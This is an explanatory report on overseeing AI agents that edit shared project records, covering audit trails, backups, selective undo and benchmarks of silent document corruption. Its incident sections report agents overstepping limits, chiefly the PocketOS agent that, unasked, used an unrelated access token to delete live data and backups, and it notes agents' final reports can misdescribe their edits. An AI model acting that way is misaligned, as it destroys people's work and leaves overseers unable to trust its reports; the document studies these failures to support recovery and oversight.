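# Overseeing and auditing AI agents that change shared project documents, schedules and records

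## What AI agents change in a shared project

Organisations working together on a building contract, an engineering programme or a software release usually keep their working material, such as drawings, schedules and lists of open questions, in a shared project space. This is a platform or folder they can all reach. For a long time, people typed in the changes or simple scripts copied data from elsewhere. In 2026, several companies that sell these platforms began to let AI agents make changes too. Oversight covers what the agents can change, how somebody checks their changes, and how to undo bad ones. Auditing means working out afterwards, from the records, what changed, which agent or person changed it, and on whose authority.

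An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, including tools that change files and records. An agent can add the text it drafts to a shared document itself, while a chatbot leaves that step to a person. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

In an invented example, a hospital is building an extension. The hospital is the client, and it works with a designer, a contractor, and a supplier of air-handling units, the large machines that ventilate operating theatres. All four organisations share one project space, which holds the drawings, the schedule, a task board, the minutes of a weekly meeting and a log of decisions. The contractor operates an AI agent that can write to this space. The other three run no agent, and they see only as much of the agent's work as it leaves in the space.

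### From one instruction to a series of writes

After the weekly meeting, the contractor's site manager tells the agent to "update the board from today's minutes". The language model inside the agent only produces text, so it needs tools to change the board. Tools are named functions that another system provides, each with a description of the inputs it takes. A tool call is one request to run a tool.

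The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to project platforms. The agent program first asks the platform's server for a list of tools, which may vary with the permissions attached to the request, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The program passes the list to the model, which returns the name of a tool and the values to fill in. The program sends this call to the server, which carries it out. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model uses it to produce the next call. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls this design "model-controlled", meaning that the model determines which tool runs and when.

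Suppose the hospital's board is in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, and the minutes are in Confluence, the same company's product for documents. Anthropic's *Atlassian MCP* lists the tools that its model Claude gets there, among them searchJiraIssuesUsingJql, editJiraIssue and transitionJiraIssue, which moves a task from one status to another. The minutes record that the air-handling units will arrive two weeks late, that the client accepts wider corridor doors, and that the designer has answered the contractor's question about ceiling heights. A plausible run looks like this:

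1. Read the minutes.
2. Search the board for the air-handling units.
3. Change the delivery date on the task found (a write).
4. Add a comment with the reason (a write).
5. Search the board for the corridor doors.
6. Create a task for the designer to reissue the door drawings (a write).
7. Enter the client's acceptance in the decision log (a write).
8. Search for the ceiling question.
9. Move that question to "closed" (a write).

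The agent has turned a six-word instruction into nine tool calls, five of which write data. The decision log entry goes beyond the instruction, which mentioned only the board. Routine steps can also go wrong. The search for the air-handling units may return two tasks, one for delivery and one for installation. If the model picks installation, Jira accepts the change without an error message because the date and task are both valid. "Two weeks late" also leaves open whether the units are late against the original plan or last month's forecast. The agent may fill in a date without asking which is meant, as a human planner might.

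An agent's writes differ in how much existing content they can destroy. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes labels that mark a tool as read-only or, if it changes something, as additive or destructive. The comment and the new task only add content, while the new delivery date replaces an old one. Adding to the decision log can also change existing content. If a tool saves a page by replacing its whole text, the agent has to send back every older entry along with the new one, and it can alter any of them. Atlassian's server has separate routes for read, write and destructive calls, and Atlassian's *Supported tools* links these routes to the confirmation an agent must get. Anthropic notes that the tools for deleting in Jira stay off unless an administrator enables them.

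Commercial products already work much like this. In July 2026, Atlassian announced an agent that turns a conversation in Slack, a workplace chat service, into new tasks, updates and comments in Jira.

### What the parties rely on

A deliverable is a document, drawing, model, dataset or piece of code that one party owes another. The contractor builds from the designer's drawings, the supplier manufactures to them, and the client pays for them. A wrong dimension in a drawing costs far more to correct once somebody has cut steel to it. Agents are also starting to check deliverables, including submittals, which are the product data and drawings a contractor sends for approval. In Russo's interview *Thiago da Costa of Procore* (2026), the head of AI and data at Procore, a large construction platform, said that an engineer can need ten hours to check a submittal of 100 or 200 pages against some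 3,000 pages of specifications. This is a seller's estimate, but if it is roughly right, few engineers will repeat the whole check by hand after an agent has done it.

A schedule lists the tasks, their dates and how they depend on each other. The parties agree on one version, the baseline, and measure progress and delay against it. The supplier uses the schedule to book production and transport, and the hospital uses it to plan the move of its wards. Claims for extra time or damages are based on the difference between the baseline and what happened, so changing a date can also change who owes whom money.

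Records include registers (running lists of risks, changes or open questions), minutes and decision logs. They matter most when people remember events differently. MPUG (2026), a membership and training group for project managers, notes that audits and claims routinely involve reconstructing who decided what, and when. Agents can already create or edit records with legal and financial weight. According to a release note from Datagrid (2026), the company whose agent technology Procore bought, its agents can create or edit items in Procore including incidents, invoices, payment applications, correspondence and requests for information (a contractor's formal questions to the designer). In June 2026 Procore was also promoting its shared project space as a source of the audit trail that European building teams need under the standard ISO 19650 and the Building Safety Act. Agents may therefore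 write to the same record that a regulator later inspects.

### Five records that people confuse

When something looks wrong, somebody will suggest checking "the log" or restoring it from "the history", and either term can refer to any of five things.

| Record | What it holds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change history | The platform's own list, item by item, of changes | What changed on this item, when, and under whose account? |
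| Audit log | Actions across an organisation's whole platform, kept for administrators and auditors | What did this account do, and where else did it do it? |
| Agent trace | One agent run: instruction, tool calls, results and final report | What instruction did the agent receive, and which steps followed? |
| Version history | Earlier saved states of one document | What did this document contain before? |
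| Backup | Copies of the project data, stored apart from the live platform | What can we restore if the platform's own copy is gone? |

A backup consists of snapshots, each a complete copy of the project data at one moment. Software can compare two versions of a document, or two snapshots, and produce a diff, a list of the differences between them.

Different people often hold these records. Atlassian says that every agent action in Jira appears on the work item it affected, while the raw output of the agent's session is kept in the chat history of Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. In the hospital project, all four parties might be able to see the change history, while only the administrator of the space could see the audit log and only the contractor could see the agent trace. A designer who wonders why a task about door drawings has appeared could find the entry and its time, but would need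 the contractor to provide the instruction behind it and the search results the model used.

One record cannot replace another. An audit log may show that the installation date changed at 16:04 but not that the agent mistook installation for delivery. Somebody has to read the trace to find that mistake. The trace does not reliably show what the document now contains, because the agent's final report can leave out an edit or describe it wrongly.

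### Three failures

An agent can lose or damage data. If it deletes a file, somebody usually notices when they look for it. Silent damage is wrong or missing content that an edit introduces without an error message or a report. For example, a contractor's agent might add an entry to the decision log and, in the same save, shorten an older entry, removing a condition the client attached to an approval. The page would still open and look complete.

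Changes can also go unlogged or be logged under the wrong name. Attribution links a change to the agent that made it and to the person or party that authorised it. This link is easily lost. For example, a ticket that an agent raises in Jira on a manager's behalf carries the manager's name, according to MPUG. A site manager may then have to explain an entry months later without ever having seen it.

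The third failure is records that contradict each other. The agent changes the delivery date on the board but not in the schedule, because the instruction mentioned only the board. The supplier then follows the board while the hospital follows the schedule, and both are using a genuine project record. Contracts and project procedures can settle such conflicts by naming a governing copy, the version the parties agree to rely on when copies differ. Contradictions also arise when a person and an agent edit the same item at the same time and the later save overwrites the earlier one. A version check, which blocks a save if the item has changed since the editor last read it, prevents this overwriting but does not fix a second document that nobody updated.

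A wrong name in the change history can hide the source of another error. When people find two conflicting dates, they check the history to see which was entered later and by whom. If the name is wrong, they take the question to the wrong firm.

### How far deployment has gone

In February 2026 Atlassian opened a public beta of agents in Jira, which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on the 25th. Teams could assign a task to an agent as they would to a colleague, call on it in a comment, or build it into a workflow. The feature was generally available by 20 May, when UC Today published *Why Your Next Jira Assignee Might Not Be Human* (2026). A rule can start an agent automatically when someone creates a task or drags one into a certain column, and in Atlassian's own example two agents run in parallel.

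Notion, a platform for shared pages and databases, also had custom agents in beta in February 2026. These agents can run in the background and have their own permissions, up to edit access. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* warns that someone allowed to use an agent can have it edit pages they can't access themselves.

On 11 August 2026 Atlassian made a second route, Agent2Agent, generally available for agents that other companies build. An outside agent using MCP picks each tool call itself, whereas one using Agent2Agent gives Rovo a whole task in plain language, and Rovo works out the steps and returns a result. An administrator has to enable these connections and can turn them off, according to Atlassian's *Set up Agent2Agent connections*. If the hospital's contractor used this route, an auditor might find little more than the request and the answer in the contractor's own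 agent trace, with the individual writes recorded only on Atlassian's side.

Construction platforms have so far kept people closer to each action. On 21 May 2026, Procore introduced agents in private beta that update records, generate documents and respond to events such as a new change order. It said the agents need human consent before an action becomes final. In September, Buildertrend (2026), which sells software to builders, announced an AI feature that generates and manages the submittal log shared by architects, owners and subcontractors. On 5 November, BuildOps (2026) added agents that draft quotes and build invoices for commercial contractors, with a person approving whatever goes to a customer. These details all come from company announcements, which don't show how carefully people read before they approve.

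Elsewhere the trend is towards longer runs with fewer instructions. ITPro's *Atlassian introduces 'always-on' capabilities for agentic development workflows* reported in September on agents, then in private early access, that continuously scan a Jira backlog for well-defined tasks that nobody has taken and start work on them. In October, *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents to work* (Dotson, 2026) described Rovo Work, a mode for long tasks in which a person reviews the plan at the start and the result at the end. Atlassian announced it with a protocol under which administrators give each agent an identity, an authority and a scope. But Charles Betz, an analyst at the research firm Forrester who attended the company's conference in May, judged with his colleagues that governance was struggling to keep up with agents in everyday workflows.

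It is harder to establish how much of this is daily practice. UC Today cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 senior leaders in which only a quarter of organisations had moved 40% or more of their AI pilots into production. Atlassian's usage figures suggest wider use, at least on its own platform. By the summer of 2026, Atlassian was counting more than five million tool calls through its MCP server each working day. Nearly a third of them were writes, or roughly one and a half million a day. The share of writes was about the same in February, according to LeMagIT's *Atlassian assigne les agents IA aux collaborateurs*, so writing has been an ordinary use of these connections since the server's general release. 44% of the users were outside software teams. Atlassian does not report how many of those writes somebody later had to correct.

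## Keeping copies an agent cannot delete, and restoring from them

A project team can correct a bad edit only if it still has the earlier content. The team should therefore set up recovery first, and finish before it gives any agent permission to write. A good copy helps whatever the agent did, while tests, permissions and reviews each depend on somebody guessing how an agent might go wrong.

Backups can be deleted along with the data they are meant to protect. In each of the two losses that the people involved have described in most detail, a single command deleted both the live data and the backups. Both losses involved databases behind online services, but a shared project space has the same weakness if one account can delete the data and every copy of it.

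### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system that customers do not use. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the sequence on X the next day:

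1. The agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not fit the system it was trying to reach.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database's files) at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It used an access token from an unrelated file to send Railway one delete request.
4. Railway's programming interface carried out the request with no confirmation step. The volume held the live customer data, and the backups of that volume sat on the same volume. Everything was gone in nine seconds.

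When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession", which featured prominently in headlines, is weak evidence. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the conversation so far, and it may not reflect what produced the earlier step. The delete request is much better evidence, and Railway has published the same command.

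The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, and on Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts that stop there leave out that the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a post by Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered it. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer was back up "with all their data". Neither side published a comparison of the database before and after, so the claim that all the data was recovered rests on Railway's word. Crane's post supports that claim but gives no details.

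Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's references to a Friday afternoon and the following Saturday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", but that counts from Crane's post. Leib also quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got the data back within 30 minutes of finding out, and the chief executive gave the same figure, counted from his contact with Crane. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether the data could be recovered, and recovery took about two days in total.

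When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company kept the volume for 48 hours, but a delete request from a program, such as the agent's, took effect immediately. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups, but the agent's request made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the backups themselves.

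### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On the night of 26 February 2026, the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online, lost two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, who looks after the platform, takes the blame for the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata.

The loss involved Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what it has built, called a state file. Without that file, it treats everything in the description as not yet built.

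1. Grigorev wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. His agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised him to keep it separate from the course platform. He put both in one set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform, it started to build everything again. Grigorev saw the long list of new items and stopped the run.
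3. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to it.
4. The agent unpacked the folder. This replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev let it run. The command removed everything on the list, including the database and its automatic snapshots.

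Fortune (2026) traced the incident to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. The mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also happened because two projects shared one set-up, the command removed whatever a list contained, and a person had stopped reading the plans before they ran.

Grigorev could see that AWS had made a snapshot at two that morning, but he could not open it. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy on their side that his console did not show. They restored the data, including one table of 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

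Both customers got their data back because the provider held a copy that the customer's own login could not reach. Neither had known that the copy existed. But in the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), someone asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee replied that deletion by that route was immediate and permanent. A project that relies on its platform to keep the last copy may not learn whether its data can be recovered until after the data is deleted.

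### Reports with less behind them

In October 2026 the finished edit of the Swedish edition of the television series *The Challenge* disappeared, and accounts of the cause differ. The production company Mastiff makes the series for the broadcaster TV4. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, published on 15 October, relayed a report from the newspaper Aftonbladet. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its production server, and that the agent had deleted the season.

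The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's explanation changed during the reporting. A spokesman for the show first cited a technical fault. TV4 said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said no agent had acted on its own and the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported the denial as settling the matter.

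Neither version comes with evidence an outsider could check. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4 has an interest in how its supplier's mistake looks. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* asked what the agent, if there was one, had been told to do, which matters because a person who gives an agent too much access has also made a human error. Both sides agree that the edit had no working backup and that the raw footage survived. Mastiff therefore has to cut the season again, which by Aftonbladet's account means redoing several hundred days of work, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

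The evidence is even weaker for a story from September 2026. A Reddit post said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, including the history stored by Git, a program many developers use to keep earlier versions of their files. The post has since been taken down, and the claim remains unverified. A month later TechRadar repeated it with rounded figures and no caveat. The story is technically plausible, because Git normally keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project folder, so deleting the project folder also deletes the history.

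### No rate of failure

People publish accounts of the losses that surprised or angered them. A team that restores a file in five minutes has no reason to write about it. Those who do write often have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers when he published his account, and Railway was defending its product when it published its own. Such accounts can show that a kind of failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens.

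The largest collection has the same limits. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counted 188 cases in which an AI system harmed a company's live systems without any attacker. They work for Cyera, which sells data-security products, and their article recommends the kind of controls such companies sell. They started with 7,246 public records from incident databases, the security press and online forums, dated between September 2023 and May 2026. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases, including the 188.

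The article's text gives 65 deletions, but the chart beside it shows 69. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, and the article doesn't explain how they relate to the 188. Some of the examples, such as robotaxis that stranded their passengers, have little to do with agents that edit records. The article also calls the damage "usually irreversible" and opens with PocketOS, but omits that Railway had recovered the data a month earlier.

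Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December. They may be right to attribute the jump to the wider permissions that companies gave their agents, but growing use and press interest would produce the same increase. They acknowledge that their sources favour dramatic incidents, so damage without deletion is probably undercounted. Turning the 188 cases into a rate would also require the number of agent runs that ended well, which is probably very large, judging by Atlassian's daily count of agent writes.

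So a project manager cannot work out from this material how likely a loss is. Separate copies are worth keeping even without that estimate, because one command can delete both data and backups, as happened at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, and a separate copy costs little compared with the value of the work it protects.

### Where to keep the copies

A copy protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. The simplest arrangement is to keep the backup in a separate account that the agent cannot open with any login it holds or could find on its operator's computers. In the hospital project, the client could hold the copies, because the contractor runs the agent and a stray password is most likely to be on the contractor's machines.

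After the loss, Grigorev added several layers of protection. He made backups that Terraform does not manage, so its destroy command no longer deletes them. He put further copies in a separate AWS storage service and turned on versioning there, which keeps earlier versions when somebody deletes a file. He also switched on deletion protection for the database, which blocks deletion until somebody turns the setting off. Grigorev points out that anyone with the right command can still do that, so the setting only slows an agent down. Keeping copies in an account the agent cannot enter stops it from deleting them.

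If all copies are with a single supplier, one failure at that supplier can make them all unavailable. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, though no AI agent was involved. The fund had replicated its data between regions, but this did not stop the deletion. It kept its data because it also had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). On 20 May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A Railway customer whose only backup was on Railway would have had to wait for it to come back online before restoring anything.

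Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, because the platform hides the deleted item and removes it permanently only after a set period. In May 2026 a Railway user deleted the wrong volume, and an automatic reply pointed to an emailed link that would restore it if used within 48 hours (shawn-gay, 2026, *Postgres DB Recovery*). The delay has to be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking. If the contractor's agent deletes a folder at 17:00 on a Friday and the team returns at 08:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed, which is too late for a 48-hour window. The delay also fails if the agent's account can empty the recycle bin.

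Delayed deletion protects the container, but an agent can still destroy the contents and leave the container in place. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer had run a command that removes the tables inside a database. The customer asked for the same rescue as PocketOS but was told that the two were "very different scenarios", because nobody had deleted the volume. In a project space, emptying every row of the risk register would not trigger a delay, even if deleting the register would.

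If an agent replaces a page with a worse one, anybody with edit rights can usually restore an earlier version from the version history in a minute or two. But version history is stored on the same platform as the document and may disappear when somebody permanently deletes the document. It also rarely covers related data such as links between tasks or access rights. Version history is the quicker way to fix a bad edit, but it cannot replace a backup.

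### How much work a project can afford to lose

Two targets determine what kind of backup a project needs. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that the project accepts losing. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable wait between the loss and when people can work again. The project should set both targets according to how much the loss would harm the people who use the material.

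For the hospital extension, the parties might agree on the following.

| Material | Most recent work they can lose | Longest wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | One hour | One working day | Nobody can reliably recreate what the client agreed to, but few people need it at once |
| Drawings | One working day | Four hours | The designer keeps the originals, but crews on site build from the shared copies |
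| Schedule | One working day | One working day | The contractor's planner has a recent copy |
| Task board | Four hours | Four hours | All four parties use it to plan their day |

A nightly snapshot would meet the target for drawings and the schedule but miss the other two. Suppose the four parties together make 30 changes an hour between 07:00 and 17:00, and the platform takes a snapshot at 02:00. When the contractor's agent wipes part of the decision log at 16:04 on Tuesday, the parties have made about 272 changes since the last snapshot. With hourly snapshots, they would have made about two.

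This assumes that somebody notices immediately. If the designer discovers the damage at 11:00 on Wednesday, people have made another 148 changes since it happened. The snapshot from early Wednesday already contains the damage, so a full restore has to go back to Tuesday at 02:00 and discards about 420 changes. Hourly snapshots would reduce the loss to 150 changes, but more frequent ones would barely reduce it further, because nearly all of those changes came after the damage. To lose fewer, people have to notice the damage sooner or undo it more selectively.

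Late discovery also affects how long the project needs to keep its copies. Railway's *Backups* page describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, each with its own storage period, so users can restore from copies older than the newest one. For MySQL databases, Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which lets the user choose the exact moment to restore. The system creates a new database beside the damaged one, loads the last full backup before that moment and replays the recorded changes up to it. If a needed file is missing, the restore stops, so nobody unknowingly receives an incomplete database. However, the archive goes back only seven days. If an agent removes a condition from the hospital's decision log and nobody looks at that entry until the monthly payment, only a monthly copy, or a weekly copy kept long enough, will help.

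Most of the waiting time depends on people. With a four-hour target, the hospital project might need 30 minutes to confirm the loss, 90 minutes to reach the one person who can open the backup account, 75 minutes to load the data and 60 minutes to check it. The total is four and a quarter hours, which misses the target. Having a second person with access who can be reached in 30 minutes would cut the total to three and a quarter hours without any new technology. PocketOS had the same problem on a larger scale when it waited two days for a restore that took half an hour.

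Such figures are guesses until somebody tries a restore. Grigorev had backups before February but had never tested a full restore. Since then, a program has created a new database from the latest backup every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counted the rows in one table with a simple query. Grigorev keeps the newest of these databases as a spare to switch to if the live one fails.

A row count proves only that the database opens and contains something, so the hospital project would need a fuller test. A useful rehearsal restores the whole space to a separate location, with the agent disconnected so it cannot act on the copy. Somebody then compares the number of tasks and files with the original, opens a sample of drawings, follows links from tasks to documents, and checks that each party can see what it should and nothing else. They also time the exercise from the first phone call.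 If the result misses the targets, the agent should not have write access yet.

### Undoing one agent's edits

A full restore suits a disaster that leaves little worth keeping. More often, an agent makes a few bad changes among hundreds of good ones by other people, and restoring the last snapshot would also delete everyone else's work since then. The team wants to remove only the agent's edits, which is called selective undo and is harder than it sounds.

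Take the agent run after the weekly meeting, and suppose that the agent did move the installation date by mistake. By the time the site manager sees the wrong date, the following has happened:

- The supplier has rebooked its lorries to fit the new date.
- The hospital's planner has moved the opening of a ward.
- The designer has attached two revised door drawings to the task that the agent created.

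Removing the agent's comment is easy, because nothing depends on it. Deleting the new task would also delete the designer's drawings. Restoring the old installation date will not change the arrangements already made for the lorries and the ward. If somebody has already corrected the date by hand, a simple undo might overwrite the correction.

The team therefore has to check each of the agent's edits separately. If the field still holds what the agent wrote and nothing else depends on it, they can put back the old value. If somebody has changed the field since, that person should decide whether to restore it. If other items depend on the field, the team has to find and correct those too. The change history helps show whether the field has changed since the agent's edit, but it seldom records that a person read a date and acted on it.

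For *Cassette-Editor*, Zeng and Zhong (2026) built a video editor in which people and an agent work on the same project. Each accepted change, whoever made it, becomes one step in a shared history. The agent can undo whole steps, and if somebody makes a new edit after an undo, the editor keeps the undone steps on a separate branch. To reverse one old step and keep what came later, the agent looks up the project as it was before that step and writes the old value into the current version as a new edit. For example, it can return a title to its earlier position without changing cuts made afterwards. This forward correction leaves both the original change and its reversal in the history.

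Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the system passed 92 of 93 trials in the test, while a version with only basic tools passed 48. Four of the 31 requests were for this kind of selective undo. If each request had three trials, as the totals suggest, at least 11 of the 12 undo trials succeeded.

A video project is an easy setting for undo, however, because the editing software records which title is attached to which clip and moves the title when the clip moves. When Zeng and Zhong switched off these automatic adjustments, the system passed 199 of 232 trials on edits with dependent elements, down from 230. In the hospital project, the link between the installation date and the supplier's lorries is in an email or somebody's memory, where an undo function cannot follow it. The video test was also small, using two short documentaries and requests the researchers wrote themselves.

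Selective undo only reverses changes inside the project space. It cannot take back an email an agent has sent, an order it has placed or a payment it has triggered. When PocketOS first restored its database, from a three-month-old copy, its newest customers were missing, but the payment company Stripe still had them on file and kept billing them. Crane expected that matching the restored database to Stripe's records would take weeks.

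For such effects, the best available remedy is a compensating action, a further step that offsets the first. Database engineers have used these for decades in transactions that span several systems. Examples include cancelling an order, refunding a payment, and emailing the right delivery date to everyone who received the wrong one. Compensation is often incomplete, because the supplier may charge for the cancelled lorry and the recipients have already read the first email. The Cassette-Editor trials do not cover compensation, since every change in them stays inside one project file.

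Before granting the agent write access, the hospital project can list the agent's tools and note how each one's effect would be reversed and by whom. For an edit to a task, the entry might be "restore the old value, contractor's planner". For a message to the supplier, it would be a correction by phone and in writing. Some tools, such as one that sends a formal notice under the contract, will have effects that there is no acceptable way to reverse. For these, the agent can prepare the text, and a person sends it.

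## Testing an agent for silent damage to documents

Backups may not help with silent damage, because the project could discard its last good copy before anyone notices that something is wrong. The contractor can test its agent beforehand on copies of the project's own files to estimate how often it causes such damage.

### How a successful edit does damage

Suppose entry 47 in the hospital's decision log reads: "Client accepts corridor doors 1,350 mm wide, provided the fire consultant confirms the rating." When the contractor's agent adds an entry with a tool that replaces the whole page, the language model has to write out entry 47 again too. It generates each word as a likely continuation of the instruction, the old page and the text so far, rather than copying the old text mechanically as a word processor would. Each word nearly always matches the old page, but entry 47 might stop at "wide",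 or give the width as 1,530 mm. The model might also merge two questions about ceiling heights, one for the ward and one for the corridor, into a single row.

The platform accepts the page because the format is valid and the account has permission to save. Every sentence still makes sense, so a reader would spot the missing condition only by remembering it or comparing the new version with the old one.

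Tools that change one cell or paragraph at a time leave an agent less text to rewrite, but the agent can still damage the document silently. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested agents on spreadsheets, slides and text documents. In one task, an agent correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but left out the existing condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice. In another, a spreadsheet showed the right average but no longer updated when the source data changed. The person who ran that test reported that the agent had replaced the formula with a fixed number.

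An agent's edits can also disappear. A Word file is a compressed folder of smaller files, and some agents unpack it and edit those files directly. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that Word may then reject the document or silently discard the changes.

### DELEGATE-52

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured silent damage to documents over long series of edits. They ran 19 language models through their test, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes.

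Checking an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and experts would need a long time to write thousands of them. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its reverse. One of their documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them in date order.
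3. Software compares the result with the original ledger. A perfect model would return the same ledger, so any difference is damage.
4. The next pair of edits starts from the returned ledger, including any damage.

A run consists of ten of these round trips, so the "20 interactions" in the paper are 20 single edits, with a score after every second one.

The test has 310 sets of material. Each set contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words), several pairs of edits, and distractor files, which are on the same subject but irrelevant to the edits.

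For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks documents into parts and compares the parts. Comparing the raw text would be a poor measure, because harmless reordering changes many characters while a wrong digit changes only one. For a recipe, ingredients count for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it. To check each program, they removed a known share of a document's content and confirmed that the score fell by at least that share.

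The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models. A large drop is a fall of ten points or more in one round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
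| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. The parts of a document carry different weights, so a loss of 25 points does not mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 reached that mark with Python code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did modestly better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose. Decision logs and minutes are mostly prose, so good results with code are weak evidence of how well a model will edit them.

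The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in the weakest models but only 22% to 27% in the two Claude models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A wrong figure is probably harder to notice than missing content, which may make the document visibly shorter.

### Why the average loss per edit misleads

Small losses compound over repeated edits. Suppose every edit preserves the same share *r* of the document it receives, and 75% survives 20 edits. Then *r*^20 = 0.75, so *r* = 0.75^(1/20), or about 0.986. At that rate, an agent that loses only 1.4% of a document per edit would leave about 49% of it after 50 edits.

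The measured scores fell faster in the early edits than a constant rate of loss would give, and more slowly later. A constant rate gives 87 after ten edits, but the three best models averaged 82. In a longer run, GPT 5.4 scored 72.9 after 20 edits. Losing points at the same rate would have left it at about 21 after 100 edits, but it finished at 58.7. The long runs cycled through the same few edits, which probably kept the scores higher. When GPT 5.4 repeated one pair of edits ten times, it finished about 20 points higher than with a mixture of edits. An agent that does varied work on a document may therefore do more damage than one with a single routine job.

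The damage is also less even than the constant rate suggests. For the three best models, large drops accounted for 81% to 86% of the points lost. Half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had no large drop in 20 edits. In the other half, large drops totaled about 54 points per run, a figure derived from the paper's average of 26.6 points over all runs. A user of that model would therefore tend to get back a document that was either in fairly good condition or very seriously damaged, and seldom one that had lost a steady 1.4% per edit.

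A short trial can easily miss such failures. Only 14% of the Opus runs had a large drop in the first round trip, so a manager who tried one pair of edits would probably have seen nothing alarming. Short trials can also rank models wrongly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits and 16 points apart after 20.

### What made the damage worse

GPT 5.4 did more damage to longer documents. Laban and colleagues cut the same documents to different lengths and had the model edit them without distractor files. After two edits, it scored seven points higher on documents of 1,000 tokens than on those of 10,000. After 20 edits, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. If the hospital's parties keep each decision as a separate item rather than on one long page, the agent has less to rewrite each time.

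Irrelevant files also did some harm. GPT 5.4 finished at 71.5 with them and 77.8 without them, though the gap was less than half a point after the first round trip.

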